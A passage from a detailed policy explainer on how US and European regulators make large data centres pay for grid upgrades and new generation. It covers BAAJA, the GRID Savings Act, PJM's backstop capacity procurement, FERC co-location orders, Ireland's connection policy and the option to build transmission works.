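Goggin and colleagues estimate that utilities could collect $55 billion in transmission costs from data centres, $35 billion more than under existing policy. That is about 2.75 times the $20 billion data centres would otherwise pay. If the campus's bill rose by the same proportion, it would go from $27.4 million to about $75 million a year. That would cover the $48 million cost of its upgrades and leave $27 million towards the existing grid, so other customers would pay less than before the campus came. Real bills will vary with the cost of each site's upgrades, and the estimate depends on how many data centres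 are built.

The higher charge could discourage some projects, but probably not many of the largest, because an extra $48 million a year is small compared with the cost of the campus. It might matter more to a developer choosing between two sites, particularly if the charge is higher where upgrades are expensive.

The Institute for Progress' *How the Permitting Deal Works* (2026) summarises the aim as making data centres "pay for every cost they create". A transmission charge alone can't do that. In the earlier example, the campus also raised the price of capacity, which cost other customers $95 million a year. BAAJA adds further protections called the Ratepayer Protection Floor, but Goggin and colleagues describe these as policies that states could adopt. Customers' protection against costs other than transmission may therefore depend on which state they live in.

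Other customers won't see lower charges as soon as the law takes effect. Utilities collect transmission costs through tariffs that FERC oversees, so those tariffs have to change first. McCarthy (2026) writes in *What does BAAJA mean for FERC?* that the main question for FERC is how to prioritise its new workload. The grid operators filed their plans 17 days before Trump signed BAAJA, and may have to revise them to fit the law.

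### The GRID Savings Act

Heinrich has also introduced another bill, the *GRID Savings Act of 2026*, which is closer to the Energy Department's original proposal. It would give FERC explicit authority over the connection of large loads to the interstate grid. In June, FERC left open whether it already has that authority. FERC would have one year to issue a final rule for every transmission utility it covers, including those outside the grid operators' regions. The bill exempts transmission within Texas's main grid.

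The bill's threshold is 150 MW, three times the one FERC suggested. It combines the demand of adjacent affiliated sites and later phases of the same project, so a developer can't avoid the rule by building in stages. On-site generation isn't subtracted from demand, so a 500 MW campus with a 400 MW power plant would still count as 500 MW.

The bill's definition counts demand behind "a single point of interconnection", while FERC's covers a site with one or more such points. A developer might therefore argue that a campus with two 140 MW connections falls below the bill's threshold. The final rule could address this, because the bill requires FERC to set criteria for deciding which groups of loads count.

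A covered data centre would pay the full cost of its connection facilities. It would also pay for its network upgrades, but would then receive credits against its transmission charges, as power plants do. It could choose to build some of the works itself, and it would have to post security in case its project failed.

The Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's *GRID Savings Act*, a summary of the bill, presents this as applying the rules that power plants have followed for two decades. It calls the companies' pledge "just a promise". The bill would be easier to enforce than the pledge, but it would require less in one respect, because its credits would eventually return the data centre's payment and leave other customers exposed to the cost of expensive upgrades. The security wouldn't change this, because the bill says the security must not alter the final division of costs.

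BAAJA therefore does more to protect customers from expensive upgrades, while the GRID Savings Act would do more to standardise how data centres connect. The bill would also require that each data centre, its state commission and FERC be given the estimated and final costs of the works and an explanation of who pays for them.

In July the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the Ratepayer Protection Act, which covers loads of 100 MW or more. Its sponsor, Representative Gabe Evans, said that it "codifies President Trump's ratepayer protection pledge", according to Broadband Breakfast's *House Committee Approves Package to Address Data Centers' Growing Energy Demands*. An early text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Ratepayer Protection Act*, sets a standard under which a large load pays the "full, incremental cost" of the generation, transmission and distribution upgrades it needs.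 This standard is broader than the GRID Savings Act, which deals only with transmission. But the House bill would only require state commissions to consider the standard, and they could reject it.

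## Can data centres be made to bring their own power?

Ireland requires new data centres to provide generation or storage to match their demand. PJM proposed two weaker measures in 2026, neither of which has yet produced a power plant. One was an emergency purchase of capacity, which FERC suspended. The other was a plan to cut supply to data centres that hadn't brought their own, and FERC rejected most of it. FERC lets a data centre share a site with a power plant and buy less service from the grid, but doesn't require it to.

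Making data centres bring their own power has wide political support. In their pledge, the technology companies promised to build, bring or buy new generation. In *Energy Department Supports FERC's Call for PJM to Protect Ratepayers* (2026), the Department of Energy urged PJM to make large new users pay for the generation they need. The difficulty is deciding what counts as bringing power and who has the authority to require it.

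### Building a plant, contracting for one, or paying for capacity

A data centre can build a power plant on site, contract to buy power from a new plant elsewhere, or pay for capacity that a utility or grid operator buys on its behalf. Supply is additional if it would not exist without the data centre's money.

| Arrangement | Who carries the construction risk | Is the supply additional? | What the data centre still needs from the grid |
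|---|---|---|---|
| Plant on site | The data centre, or a developer it hires | Yes, if the plant is new | Backup and help in keeping voltage and frequency steady, unless the site is isolated |
| Contract with a new plant elsewhere | Usually the plant's developer | Yes, if the plant depended on the contract | Full transmission service |
| Capacity bought on its behalf | The developer for overruns; customers if the plant is late or unneeded | Depends on the buyer's rules | Full transmission service |

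An on-site plant puts the most risk on the data centre, which pays if the work runs late or over budget. But a campus with a grid connection can start drawing power before its plant is ready, and other customers then share the cost of the delay. The delay could last for years, since gas turbines have long waiting lists and need air permits.

Buying power from an existing plant is much easier, but it adds demand without adding supply. In 2025 Amazon agreed to buy up to 1,920 MW from the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, which has run since the 1980s. A contract like this may still help keep an old plant open.

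When the new plant is elsewhere, the contract determines who carries the risk. If the data centre agrees to a fixed price, the developer pays for any cost overrun. If a utility builds the plant itself, its other customers may end up paying. NIPSCO, an Indiana utility, is trying to avoid that through a sister company formed to help it serve large loads. FERC authorised their power contracts in November 2026, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Practice*.

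Many technology companies already buy as much wind and solar energy over a year as their data centres use. These purchases can help get new plants built, but they don't ensure there is enough capacity on a cold, windless evening. A rule about capacity has to count what a plant can deliver when the grid is short of power.

### What matching supply is worth to other customers

In the earlier capacity example, a 500 MW campus cost other customers $95 million a year by raising the auction price. If the campus also adds 500 MW of new capacity to the auction, the price can fall back, removing the extra cost. Charging the campus more for transmission would not lower the auction price, which is the best argument for requiring data centres to add supply as well as pay.

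The new plant has to be larger than the capacity it must provide, though, because grid operators discount a plant's size to allow for breakdowns and bad weather. If PJM counted a gas plant at 75% of its size, the campus would need 667 MW of gas plant to provide 500 MW of capacity, before adding any reserve.

The campus's power plant also has to be running by the time the campus opens. If the plant opens four years after the campus, other customers pay about $380 million in the meantime, and they don't get that money back when the plant opens.

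### PJM's emergency purchase

PJM's capacity auction for the year beginning June 2028 fell 6,831 MW short of what the region needs for reliable supply. The auction cleared at its price cap, so PJM couldn't attract more offers by letting the price rise. In July 2026 it proposed a one-time purchase of new capacity, called the Reliability Backstop Procurement.

The purchase offers developers a longer commitment than the ordinary auction, which buys one year at a time. PJM's *CIFP Reliability Backstop Procurement* (2026) sets out 15-year contracts that start in June 2028. A plant can open as late as June 2032, but its contract still ends in 2043, so it would get only 11 years. Plants that already have a commitment from an earlier auction can't take part.

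PJM would accept the plants offering the earliest start first, choosing the cheapest when start dates are the same. Each plant would receive the price it bid. The average price, weighted by plant size, could not exceed $555 per megawatt per day, compared with $325 in the last auction. PJM could still pay more than $555 for some plants, for example by buying half the capacity at $700 and half at $410.

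Each plant must also offer its capacity in the ordinary auctions at a price of zero, which ensures that PJM accepts it. The plant collects the auction price, and customers pay the difference between that price and the plant's bid. For a plant that bid $555, customers would pay $230 at the last auction's price. If the auction price rose above $555, the plant would pay the difference back.

| Cost of the purchase if PJM buys all 6,831 MW at $555 | Per year |
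|---|---|
| Paid through the ordinary auction, at $325 | $810 million |
| Top-up of $230 | $573 million |
| Total | $1.38 billion |

Over 15 years the top-up would come to about $8.6 billion if the auction price stayed at $325. It would be smaller if some plants opened late, and larger if auction prices fell.

The developer carries the risk of construction cost overruns, including those on the plant's own network upgrades. If the plant is late, the developer pays a penalty of 20% of its contract price, or about $20 million a year for 500 MW at $555 per MW-day. After three years, PJM cancels the contract. The developer pays no penalty if grid upgrades are the only reason for the delay, so customers carry that risk.

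The penalty is small compared with the $95 million a year that a 500 MW shortfall cost other customers in the capacity example. A higher penalty would protect those customers better but might deter developers, who would have to post more collateral and raise their bids to cover it.

The purchase also can't prevent the shortage that prompted it unless plants open by June 2028, and large plants are rarely built that fast. PJM also accepts new demand response, in which customers agree to use less power when the system is short, and which could be ready sooner.

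Alongside the purchase, PJM is introducing data-centre companies to developers so that they can sign contracts directly. It invited proposals in June and expected the matching to continue for six to nine months, according to its *Reliability Backstop Procurement* (2026). Each qualifying megawatt contracted this way reduces the amount PJM has to buy. Direct contracts leave the price and most of the risk with companies that chose to take them on, so this approach protects other customers better than a purchase on everyone's behalf.

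### FERC's decision and the new timetable

PJM had selected no plants by 2 December 2026, when it had originally planned to finish. FERC accepted most of the proposal on 29 September but suspended it for five months. FERC wanted further argument on how to divide the cost, what a utility would owe if it left PJM, and how much collateral electricity suppliers should post. FERC's chair called the situation a "mess" (Howland, 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*).

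FERC encouraged PJM to file a new version instead of arguing over the old one, and PJM filed it on 29 October. Under the plan in PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal* (2026), developers would bid between 1 and 28 March 2027, and PJM would announce the results on 10 May. The 15-year limit and the $555 ceiling stay the same, but PJM will recalculate the shortfall.

Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies think the purchase could be much smaller, as little as 630 MW, because utilities have lowered their forecasts of large loads (Howland, 2026, *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*).

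### How the bill would reach a data centre

PJM can't send a data centre a bill for its share, since states decide how to divide retail costs. The charge would instead pass through several companies:

1. PJM divides the cost among the areas that local utilities serve.
2. Within each area, it bills the companies that supply retail customers. These may be the utility itself or competing suppliers.
3. The local utility tells PJM how much of the new capacity each supplier's customers are responsible for.
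4. The supplier recovers the money from its customers, under state rules where those apply.

The July version divided the cost among areas by the forecast growth in their total demand between 2026 and 2028. The October version counts only growth in large loads, and measures it from the actual peak in the summer of 2026. An area with many new houses but no data centres would therefore pay less than under the July version.

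However, whether households pay depends on the last two steps. If a utility didn't assign the cost to particular customers, PJM's July plan would have charged everyone in the area according to their share of existing demand. PJM acknowledged that where states had no rules for data centres, it was "unclear to which customers those costs would be assigned". The American Public Power Association (2026) reports that PJM's board called state action "essential".

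Some state tariffs don't fill this gap. AEP Ohio's minimum charge covers only wires, and Virginia's excludes what Dominion spends on PJM capacity. A data centre could comply with either tariff without guaranteeing to pay for 15 years of new capacity.

If the 500 MW campus is responsible for 500 MW of the purchase at $555, the top-up would cost its supplier about $42 million a year. The July plan also required suppliers to post $1.5 million in collateral per megawatt, or $750 million for the campus. A small supplier could hardly raise that much. The October version lowers the collateral rate. Under the July plan, if a supplier failed to pay, the others would cover its debt.

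### Paying for a data centre that never opens

Consumer advocates object that PJM could bill a utility for a data centre that never opens. The charge depends on forecast demand, and the July plan would have fixed each area's share for the full 15 years.

Suppose a utility forecasts a 1,000 MW data centre, and PJM buys 500 MW of new capacity because of that forecast. The top-up is again $42 million a year. If the developer cancels, the utility still owes its share, and its other customers could have to pay $630 million over 15 years.

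Customers in one area would pay the top-up. They would benefit somewhat, because the unneeded capacity would lower auction prices, but they would share that benefit with all of PJM's other customers.

The fall in forecasts since the summer supports the objection. If PJM had bought the full 6,831 MW this autumn and the region then needed only 630 MW, customers would have owed about $520 million a year for the surplus, assuming the same top-up. Forecasts may rise again, but a 15-year commitment based on a forecast that can change this much within months is a large risk.

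PJM's amended plan reduces this risk. Utilities must report "firm" growth in large loads before the bidding starts, which should leave fewer speculative projects in the forecast, but even a firm project can fail. The most direct protection would be a contract requiring the data centre to post collateral and pay for its share of the capacity whether or not it opens. PJM can't impose such a contract on a retail customer, but a state could require one before letting a utility include the project in its forecast.

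### Why FERC rejected PJM's curtailment plan

PJM's second proposal would have let data centres connect before the region had enough capacity for them, on condition that they lost power first in a shortage. In August, PJM (2026) asked FERC to approve it under the name Interim Resource Adequacy Service.

PJM's *CIFP Framework for Service During Periods of Insufficient Resource Adequacy* (2026) covered sites with a peak demand of at least 50 MW. It would have treated any of that demand not in service by 1 June 2027 as new, including later expansions of older sites. A data centre could offset its new demand by bringing new capacity. If a campus with 500 MW of new demand brought 300 MW of capacity, the other 200 MW would be exposed to power cuts.

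PJM would have cut that uncovered demand before calling on the customers it pays to reduce their use, as Power Magazine's *PJM Widens Response to Data Center Load as Capacity Shortfalls Deepen* explains. PJM calls on those customers early in an emergency and disconnects customers without their agreement only as a last resort.

On 9 October FERC accepted PJM's definition of a large load and a registry of such sites, but rejected the rest of the plan. Troutman Energy Report says FERC rejected these parts because some appeared to fall outside its jurisdiction and PJM had not shown that the others were reasonable and free of undue discrimination.

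The first ground comes from the division of authority over electricity, which leaves retail service and generation to the states. PJM's plan would have made a retail customer's supply depend on whether the customer had brought a power plant, which comes close to a federal rule on both.

The problem of discrimination would arise if one campus opened in May 2027 and an identical one opened in July. Both would pay the same price for capacity, but only the second would face early cuts. PJM could argue that it had no capacity left to sell when the second arrived. But both would place the same burden on the grid during a shortage, and utilities have traditionally served old and new customers on equal terms.

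FERC had already turned down a stricter idea in March 2026, when it denied a complaint from PJM's market monitor, which wanted PJM to have the authority to refuse large loads it couldn't serve reliably. RTO Insider's *FERC Denies IMM Complaint* reports that FERC reasoned that reliability standards require PJM to identify a capacity shortage, but not to solve it. FERC stressed that the problem was serious but the complaint was inadequate.

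PJM therefore forecasts a shortage but has no approved way to refuse the demand behind it, or to cut that demand before other customers'. In a severe emergency, households could lose power along with data centres that brought no supply. The registry will at least help states identify which sites have brought their own power.

A state can go further, as Texas did with Senate Bill 6, which also requires large new sites to have equipment for disconnecting them in an emergency. States in PJM could write similar conditions into their utilities' tariffs, though a state that did so alone might lose projects to its neighbours. Howland reports that other grid operators included bring-your-own-capacity rules in their November filings, so FERC will have to return to the subject.

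### Sharing a site with a power plant

A data centre next to a power plant can take electricity directly from it, an arrangement called co-location. FERC ruled in December 2025 that PJM's tariff lacked fair and clear terms for co-location, and refined its decision in June 2026.

FERC decided that a data centre supplied entirely by the plant next door still uses the transmission grid and should pay towards it. The campus is synchronised with the wider grid, which helps to keep its frequency steady and can restart the plant after a blackout. Morgan Lewis' *FERC Directs Co-Location Reforms in PJM* (2025) explains that a co-located data centre must pay for services like these even when it draws no energy from the grid.

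FERC also limited netting, in which a customer subtracts its own generation from its demand. If the 500 MW campus could net the output of a 500 MW plant, its demand would appear to be zero and PJM would not plan capacity for it. If the plant then broke down, the grid could have to supply all 500 MW. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Addresses Arguments on Rehearing* (2026) notes that FERC found PJM's netting rules for retail customers unreasonable. FERC has since approved a 50 MW limit, citing the risks of reduced reliability and cost shifts, according to Blank Rome (2026).

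Under the June order, FERC (2026) requires anyone buying transmission for a co-located data centre to choose from a set of services:

- **Ordinary network service** covers the campus's full demand. While the utility builds the necessary upgrades, the campus can use an interim, non-firm version, which PJM may interrupt.
- **Firm contract demand** guarantees service up to a limit that the customer chooses.
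- **Non-firm contract demand** also has a limit, but PJM can cut the service when the system is short.

Policy Gradients' *Standby or Stand Firm* explains that the interim service costs the same as ordinary transmission but has no capacity charge, because PJM can interrupt it. The service suits a campus that wants full service eventually and would otherwise wait years for upgrades. With firm contract demand, PJM plans only for the contracted limit, and the customer pays penalties for exceeding it.

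Suppose the campus builds a 500 MW plant on site and contracts for 100 MW of firm service, which the grid has room to provide. If the plant fails, the campus must cut its use to 100 MW or run backup generators. The table compares only transmission costs, assuming that the campus pays the average price for the service it takes.

| Service for the 500 MW campus | Campus pays per year | Other customers pay per year |
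|---|---|---|
| Full service, $400 million of upgrades | $27.4 million | $520.6 million |
| Isolated from the grid | nothing | $500 million |
| 100 MW of firm service, no upgrades | $5.2 million | $494.8 million |
| Full service, no upgrades | $25 million | $475 million |

A data centre that contracts for 100 MW instead of full service saves other customers about $26 million a year where the grid is full, but costs them about $20 million in lost contributions where the grid has room to spare. A rule that pushed every data centre towards its own plant would give up those contributions where connecting data centres is cheapest.

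Commissioner Judy Chang supported the June order but remains concerned that the new services could shift costs. Chang (2026) writes that reports on the services' use will help FERC check whether they shift costs, and that she is ready to consider changes if they do.

None of these services makes the supply additional if the plant next door was already serving the region.

### Ireland's connection policy

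Data centres used 22% of Ireland's metered electricity in 2024, about five times their 2023 share in the United States. The grid around Dublin had so little spare capacity that the national grid operator had in effect stopped accepting new data centres there. In December 2025 the energy regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities, adopted a policy for connecting new data centres to the grid.

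A new data centre must provide generation or storage equal to the demand it requests, on site or nearby. This capacity must take part in the wholesale market, so that it serves the whole system and not just the data centre. The operator must also meet at least 80% of its yearly demand with additional renewable electricity generated in Ireland, but has six years after connecting to do so.

Renewable energy offsets the data centre's consumption over the year, while the generation or storage covers the hours when wind and sunshine are scarce. A US company that relies on yearly wind and solar purchases would meet only the renewable energy requirement.

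The data centre carries the construction risk, as it does with any plant it builds for itself. The Irish obligation is attached to the data centre's grid connection, which makes it much firmer than the American pledge. Ireland also avoids the conflict that defeated PJM's plan, because one national regulator oversees both the electricity network and supply. In PJM, FERC shares that authority with 13 states and Washington, D.C.

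The policy has drawbacks. Batteries can cover an evening peak but not a calm week in winter, so many developers will probably choose gas, which makes Ireland's climate targets harder to meet. The data centre still needs a grid connection, and the policy doesn't add the lines that Dublin lacks. It is too early to know how many developers will accept the terms and how many will go to another country.

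### The cost of leaving the shared grid

Some developers plan to run data centres without a grid connection, at least at first. This avoids the wait for upgrades and protects other customers from almost every cost described so far. However, an isolated campus needs far more spare equipment, because it cannot draw on other plants when one of its own fails.

Suppose the 500 MW campus uses 100 MW gas units, each out of service 5% of the time, independently of the others. The table shows how often the campus would have less than 500 MW.

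| Units installed | Total size | Hours a year below 500 MW |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 500 MW | 1,982 |
| 6 | 600 MW | 287 |
| 7 | 700 MW | 33 |
| 8 | 800 MW | 3 |

To limit shortages to a few hours a year, the campus must install 60% more generating capacity than it uses. A large grid needs a reserve of roughly 20%, because hundreds of plants are unlikely to fail together and customers' demand peaks at different times. At an assumed $2,000 per kilowatt, the campus's three spare units would cost $600 million, more than the $400 million of network upgrades they help it avoid.

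The campus could manage with fewer spares if it used batteries and backup generators, or postponed some of its computing. Smaller units would also help, since losing one would matter less. But real failures aren't fully independent, since a break in the gas supply could stop every unit at once.

The spare units are wasteful, and the waste matters more when many companies buy them, because the companies compete with utilities for turbines and construction crews and so raise the cost of the plants everyone else needs. A regulator might still see no reason to object, because other customers don't pay for the spare units. Buying them also makes sense for a company that earns more from opening early than the units cost.

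Connecting the campus to the grid would put its spare units to use. With eight units, it would have at least 200 MW to sell about 94% of the time, and in a shortage that power could go to other customers. Ireland requires its data centres' plants to be available to the market. A rule that only required a data centre to supply itself could leave the spare units idle.

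## Who is legally allowed to build the works?

In most of the United States, only the local utility may build the shared grid works that a data centre needs, even when the operator pays for all of them. The tariffs and contracts described earlier determine what the operator owes, but they leave construction to the utility.

FERC lets power-plant developers build some of the works that connect their plants to the grid, under a right called the option to build. In October 2025 the Energy Department proposed giving large loads the same right, but FERC's June 2026 order to PJM did not take up the proposal. Even if FERC adopted it, the utility would build most of the expensive upgrades.

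### Franchises and private lines

The state usually gives a utility the exclusive right to serve a territory, and a city or county may grant it a franchise to run wires along and across public roads. In most states, the utility can also force landowners to sell it a route. A data-centre developer normally has none of these rights, so it must reach an agreement with every landowner along a private line, and a single refusal can block the route.

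States restrict competing lines because two sets of wires along the same street would usually cost more than one. The restriction also protects the revenue a utility uses to meet its duty to serve everyone in its territory.

A company can generally generate power and use it on its own land. The difficulty begins when its wires cross a public road or supply somebody else, because many states treat anyone who sells electricity to another customer as a public utility. Two disputes over solar panels show how much the answer varies:

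- In North Carolina, a non-profit group put panels on a church and charged the church for the power. In 2018 the state's supreme court upheld a ruling that the group was acting as a public utility in Duke Energy's territory.
- In Iowa, a developer planned a similar deal with the city of Dubuque. The state's supreme court decided in 2014 that the deal would not make the developer a public utility.

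These rules also affect data centres with their own power plants. With FERC's authorisation, the 500 MW campus could sell power from its spare generating units on the wholesale market, but state law might stop it from selling the same power to the factory next door. A landlord that runs a power plant and bills its data-centre tenants for electricity could face the same problem.

FERC's June 2026 orders leave these state restrictions in place (law firm Van Ness Feldman, *FERC Acts on Large Load Integration*, 2026).

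Some states have loosened their rules on who can supply power. A 2025 Utah law lets customers that need at least 100 MW sign contracts with other suppliers under certain conditions, and New Hampshire has exempted some off-grid suppliers from utility regulation. Such laws make it easier for a data centre to obtain its own power, but they don't give it the right to rebuild the utility's lines.

### Rights of first refusal

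A right of first refusal can also shut out transmission companies from outside the area. It gives the existing utility the first chance to build a new line there, so a rival can build the line only if the utility declines.

In 2011 FERC told utilities to remove this right from their federal tariffs for new lines whose cost a whole region shares, so that developers would compete to build them. Utilities kept their priority for local lines and for upgrades to equipment they already owned. About a dozen states then passed laws to protect their utilities, and transmission companies challenged several of those laws in court.

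| State | What the courts did |
|---|---|
| Minnesota | A federal appeals court upheld the law in 2020 |
| Texas | A federal appeals court ruled against the 2019 law in 2022 |
| Iowa | The state supreme court suspended the 2020 law in 2023 |
| Indiana | A federal judge blocked the 2023 law in December 2024; an appeals court lifted the block in March 2025 |

Most of these cases concern whether a state is discriminating against companies from other states, which the US Constitution restricts. The Texas law let companies build new transmission lines in a region of the state only if they already owned transmission there. NextEra, a Florida-based energy company, had already won a competition to build the Hartburg-Sabine line in eastern Texas when the law stopped the project. The appeals court sided with NextEra and the US Justice Department's antitrust division, according to Bracewell's *Fifth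 Circuit Condemns Texas Transmission ROFR Law on Constitutional Grounds*.

Indiana's law covers new interstate lines that connect to a utility's existing equipment, according to Judge Hamilton's appeals court opinion (2025). The utilities argued that they would build the lines well, respond faster to disasters and save customers money (WBOI, 2024). The lower court found that ordinary regulation could protect those interests. About $2.7 billion of planned projects lay wholly or partly in Indiana, according to Inside INdiana Business' *Judge blocks ‘right of first refusal’ law on electric transmission projects*.

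The appeals court lifted the block because the challengers lacked standing (the right to bring the case). The Wisconsin Utilities Association's *Seventh Circuit reinstates Indiana’s Right of First Refusal law* emphasises the judges' reasoning that federal rules explicitly allow such state laws. But a ruling on standing doesn't settle whether the law is constitutional, so the appeals courts remain divided.

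Whether competition would lower costs is also disputed. A blog post from Lewis & Clark Law School argues that these laws may cost customers billions of dollars. A 2019 Brattle study, commissioned by a transmission developer that wanted more competition, estimated that competition could save 20% to 30%. Concentric, working for existing utilities, disputed the estimate. A low bid alone is weak evidence of savings, because the final cost may be higher.

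Striking down these laws would change little for most data centres, because utilities plan most of the necessary upgrades locally. In PJM, such upgrades become "Supplemental Projects", which rival developers don't bid for. FERC notes that PJM checks only that these projects don't harm the reliability of the wider grid.

Regional projects can also be exempt from competition if they are urgently needed for reliability. Cicio (2026), in *FERC must take action to protect ratepayers from higher transmission costs*, accuses SPP, the grid operator for much of the central United States, of misusing this exemption to favour existing utilities. Cicio chairs a coalition that campaigns for competition in transmission, so this is one side's account. But data centres make the problem more likely, because their operators want power sooner than a competition followed by construction would normally allow.

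### What a power-plant developer may build

FERC created the option to build in 2003. At first, a developer could use it only if the utility couldn't meet the developer's proposed dates. FERC dropped that condition in 2018, so a developer can now choose to build because it expects to do the work faster or more cheaply.

The option covers the utility's part of the connection facilities. It also covers stand-alone network upgrades, which a developer can build without affecting the grid's daily operation. A new switching station on an empty site may qualify as a stand-alone upgrade, but replacing the wires on a working line does not.

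The process has five main steps:

1. The developer tells the utility that it will build, and they list the works in the connection agreement.
2. The utility provides its technical standards. The developer designs the works, and the utility must approve the design.
3. The developer buys the equipment and hires the builders. The utility can inspect the works at any time, and the developer must correct anything that falls short.
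4. The developer pays for the utility's oversight and covers claims that arise from the construction.
5. Once the utility accepts the works, it takes control of them and normally becomes their owner. It then operates and maintains them.

The developer therefore manages construction but doesn't end up owning part of the grid. An upgrade qualifies only if the developer and the utility agree that it is stand-alone. If the utility disagrees, it has 15 days to give a written technical explanation.

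The table applies these rules to the 500 MW campus, assuming $100 million of connection facilities and the usual $400 million of network upgrades. The split within each total is invented.

| Works | Cost | Could the campus build them under the power-plant rules? |
|---|---|---|
| The campus's own substation | $60 million | Yes, without needing the option |
| The utility's connection facilities | $40 million | Yes |
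| A new switching station on an empty site | $80 million | Yes, if both sides agree that it is stand-alone |
| Rebuilt lines and larger transformers elsewhere | $320 million | No |

The option would cover $120 million of the $500 million. The utility would still do the $320 million of work on the existing grid, and would normally make the final connection between the new switching station and its live line.

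FERC mostly excludes shared lines for practical reasons. To rebuild a working line, the utility has to switch it off and reroute the power. The grid operator has to approve the outage and may refuse it in hot weather, when demand is high. If several customers sent their own crews to connected parts of the grid, one crew's delay could disrupt another's planned outage.

A separate problem arises when two power plants need the same new substation, because each developer might want to build it to its own schedule. In 2023 FERC allowed developers in the same study group to build shared works together, provided that they all sign an agreement on responsibilities and payment and that no customer outside the group needs the works.

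The option's limited scope also limits how much time it can save. Suppose the campus could finish the switching station in two years instead of the utility's three and a half, but the utility needs five years to rebuild the lines. The campus would still wait five years for full service. It would gain from finishing the station early only if it could use some power in the meantime, for example through the interim service that PJM may interrupt. In its June order, FERC asks PJM to extend that service to flexible large loads that don't share a site with a power plant, or explain why it shouldn't.

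### The proposal to include large loads

The Energy Department's October 2025 proposal to FERC would have given large loads "the same (or equivalent) option to build" that power plants have. A summary by the law firm McGuireWoods, *FERC Establishes Proceeding to Consider DOE Directive on Large Load Transmission Interconnection*, lists this as the ninth of the department's 14 principles.

The June 2026 order to PJM contains neither an option to build for large loads nor a request for PJM to explain the omission. None of the main proposals that Howland lists from the grid operators' November filings would let a data centre build network upgrades either.

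FERC may have been wary of the legal risk. Power plants sell at wholesale, which puts their connections under federal authority, but most data centres buy at retail. Four days after the department sent its proposal, FERC rejected a large-load plan from Tri-State, a western power cooperative. Several of its provisions intruded on states' authority over retail rates, according to Stoel Rives' *Department of Energy Proposes Rules to FERC on Large Load Interconnections*.

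The GRID Savings Act would settle the question of FERC's authority and give data centres an option to build. Without waiting for Congress, a state commission could require its utilities to let customers build connection facilities to the utilities' standards, since those facilities serve only one site.

### What the utility gains by building

Utilities have a financial reason to keep the work, because they generally earn no return on equipment a customer has paid for. The table compares the main arrangements for the $400 million of upgrades, using the 7% return and 40-year life from the earlier examples.

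| Who pays at the start | Utility's return in the first year | Utility's return over 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| The utility | $28 million | $574 million |
| The campus, with no refund | None | None |
| The campus, with credits | Almost none | Grows as the utility refunds the campus |

Part of the return goes to lenders as interest, so not all of it is profit, but the total across a region is still large. Buckeye, the Ohio transmission customer, told FERC that about 10 gigawatts of growth in Dominion's area, largely from data centres, had led to roughly $12 billion of transmission investment across PJM. At a 7% return, that investment would earn about $840 million in its first full year.

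A utility's return depends on who finances the works, not on who builds them. The utility could let the data-centre operator manage construction, then buy the finished equipment at cost and earn its usual return on it. If utilities still objected, the return couldn't be their only reason.

Utilities value the right to finance upgrades enough to have fought for it in court. In 2015 FERC stopped utilities in MISO, the grid operator for much of the Midwest, from insisting on financing a new power plant's network upgrades themselves. The utilities objected that they would have to own and run the equipment, and bear the risks, without earning a profit. In 2018 a federal appeals court ruled that FERC hadn't properly answered this objection, and FERC restored the utilities' right. In 2024 FERC reopened the issue by asking four grid operators, including MISO and PJM, to justify the practice.

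The utilities' complaint has some merit, because they may be liable if a substation that a customer paid for fails and injures someone. Regulators could pay them a fee for taking on that risk, which would cost much less than a return on the full construction cost.

The same incentive can affect which upgrade the utility chooses. Better sensors and power-flow controls can sometimes let existing lines carry more power, often within one to three years. If a $40 million package of such equipment could replace the $400 million upgrade, the utility's first-year return would fall from $28 million to $2.8 million. In its June order, FERC asks PJM to make sure every large-load study covers these alternatives, and to explain any decision to build traditional upgrades instead. But it doesn't require utilities to use the cheaper equipment.

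Utilities have reasons to connect a data centre quickly, since a large customer brings in revenue and helps justify more investment. But when an operator wants to build the works itself, the utility controls most of what the operator depends on. It writes the standards, approves the design and requests the outages. A utility could slow the work by repeatedly asking for design changes, and an outsider would find it hard to tell excessive caution from a real safety concern.

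### Safety, reliability and liability

Utilities reply that they need this control because mistakes on a high-voltage grid are dangerous. Protective relays disconnect faulty equipment, and a badly set one can cut power to thousands of customers or fail to isolate a fault. Unusual equipment also slows repairs, because the utility may have no spare parts and its crews may not know the design.

These are good reasons for strict standards and inspections, but they don't show that only the utility can manage construction. Utilities often hire outside contractors to build substations and lines. Under the power-plant rules, a utility can reject a poor design, inspect the works and refuse to accept them until the developer corrects any faults.

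Liability is harder to settle because some defects appear years later. The developer covers claims that arise from construction, but if a transformer fails early and the developer's project company has no money left, the utility and its other customers could bear the cost. A long warranty backed by collateral would reduce this risk, but it would add to the cost and might cancel out the savings on smaller projects.

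### Contestable works in Great Britain

Great Britain has long let independent firms compete with local network companies to build new connections. The customer can split the job into contestable works, which any accredited firm may carry out, and non-contestable works, which the network company carries out. Contestable works typically include the new cables and substations that link a site to the existing network. Reinforcing that network is normally non-contestable.

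An independent firm must first gain accreditation for the type of work and the voltage. It then designs and builds the connection to agreed standards, and the local network company inspects the finished equipment and takes it over. The customer can instead choose an independent network company to own the equipment. That company may pay the developer for the equipment because it expects to earn money from using it.

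This arrangement separates construction from ownership more fully than the American option to build, and gives the customer a choice in both. It also supports the argument that accredited outsiders can work safely on equipment that will join a public network. Independent firms have been especially successful on new housing estates, where the work is repetitive.

From 2010 the British regulator, Ofgem, also let the network companies add a 4% profit margin to contestable work in parts of the market where it thought competition was possible. The margin gave the companies some reward for the work and left rivals room to compete on price.

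But competition did not develop smoothly, because independent firms needed the network companies they were competing with to say where they could connect, approve their designs and make the final connections. Ofgem concluded in 2015 that this dependence was holding back competition, and a new code of practice let qualified independents do more of these tasks themselves. In 2016 the network company SSE gave Ofgem binding commitments after an investigation into whether it had disadvantaged its rivals. Ofgem made no finding that SSE had broken the law.

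An American option to build for large loads would probably face the same problem. The right to build has limited value if the utility can take months to approve a drawing, so the rule would need approval deadlines and a quick way to settle disputes.

The British record is weaker evidence of how much time a 500 MW campus could save, because most contestable work is on local networks, at lower voltages than such a campus needs. Ireland is a closer comparison because it lets large customers build their own connections to the transmission grid and then hand them over. In both countries, the network companies keep responsibility for most reinforcement of existing shared lines, and data centres often have to wait for that work.

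## How long do permits and environmental review take?

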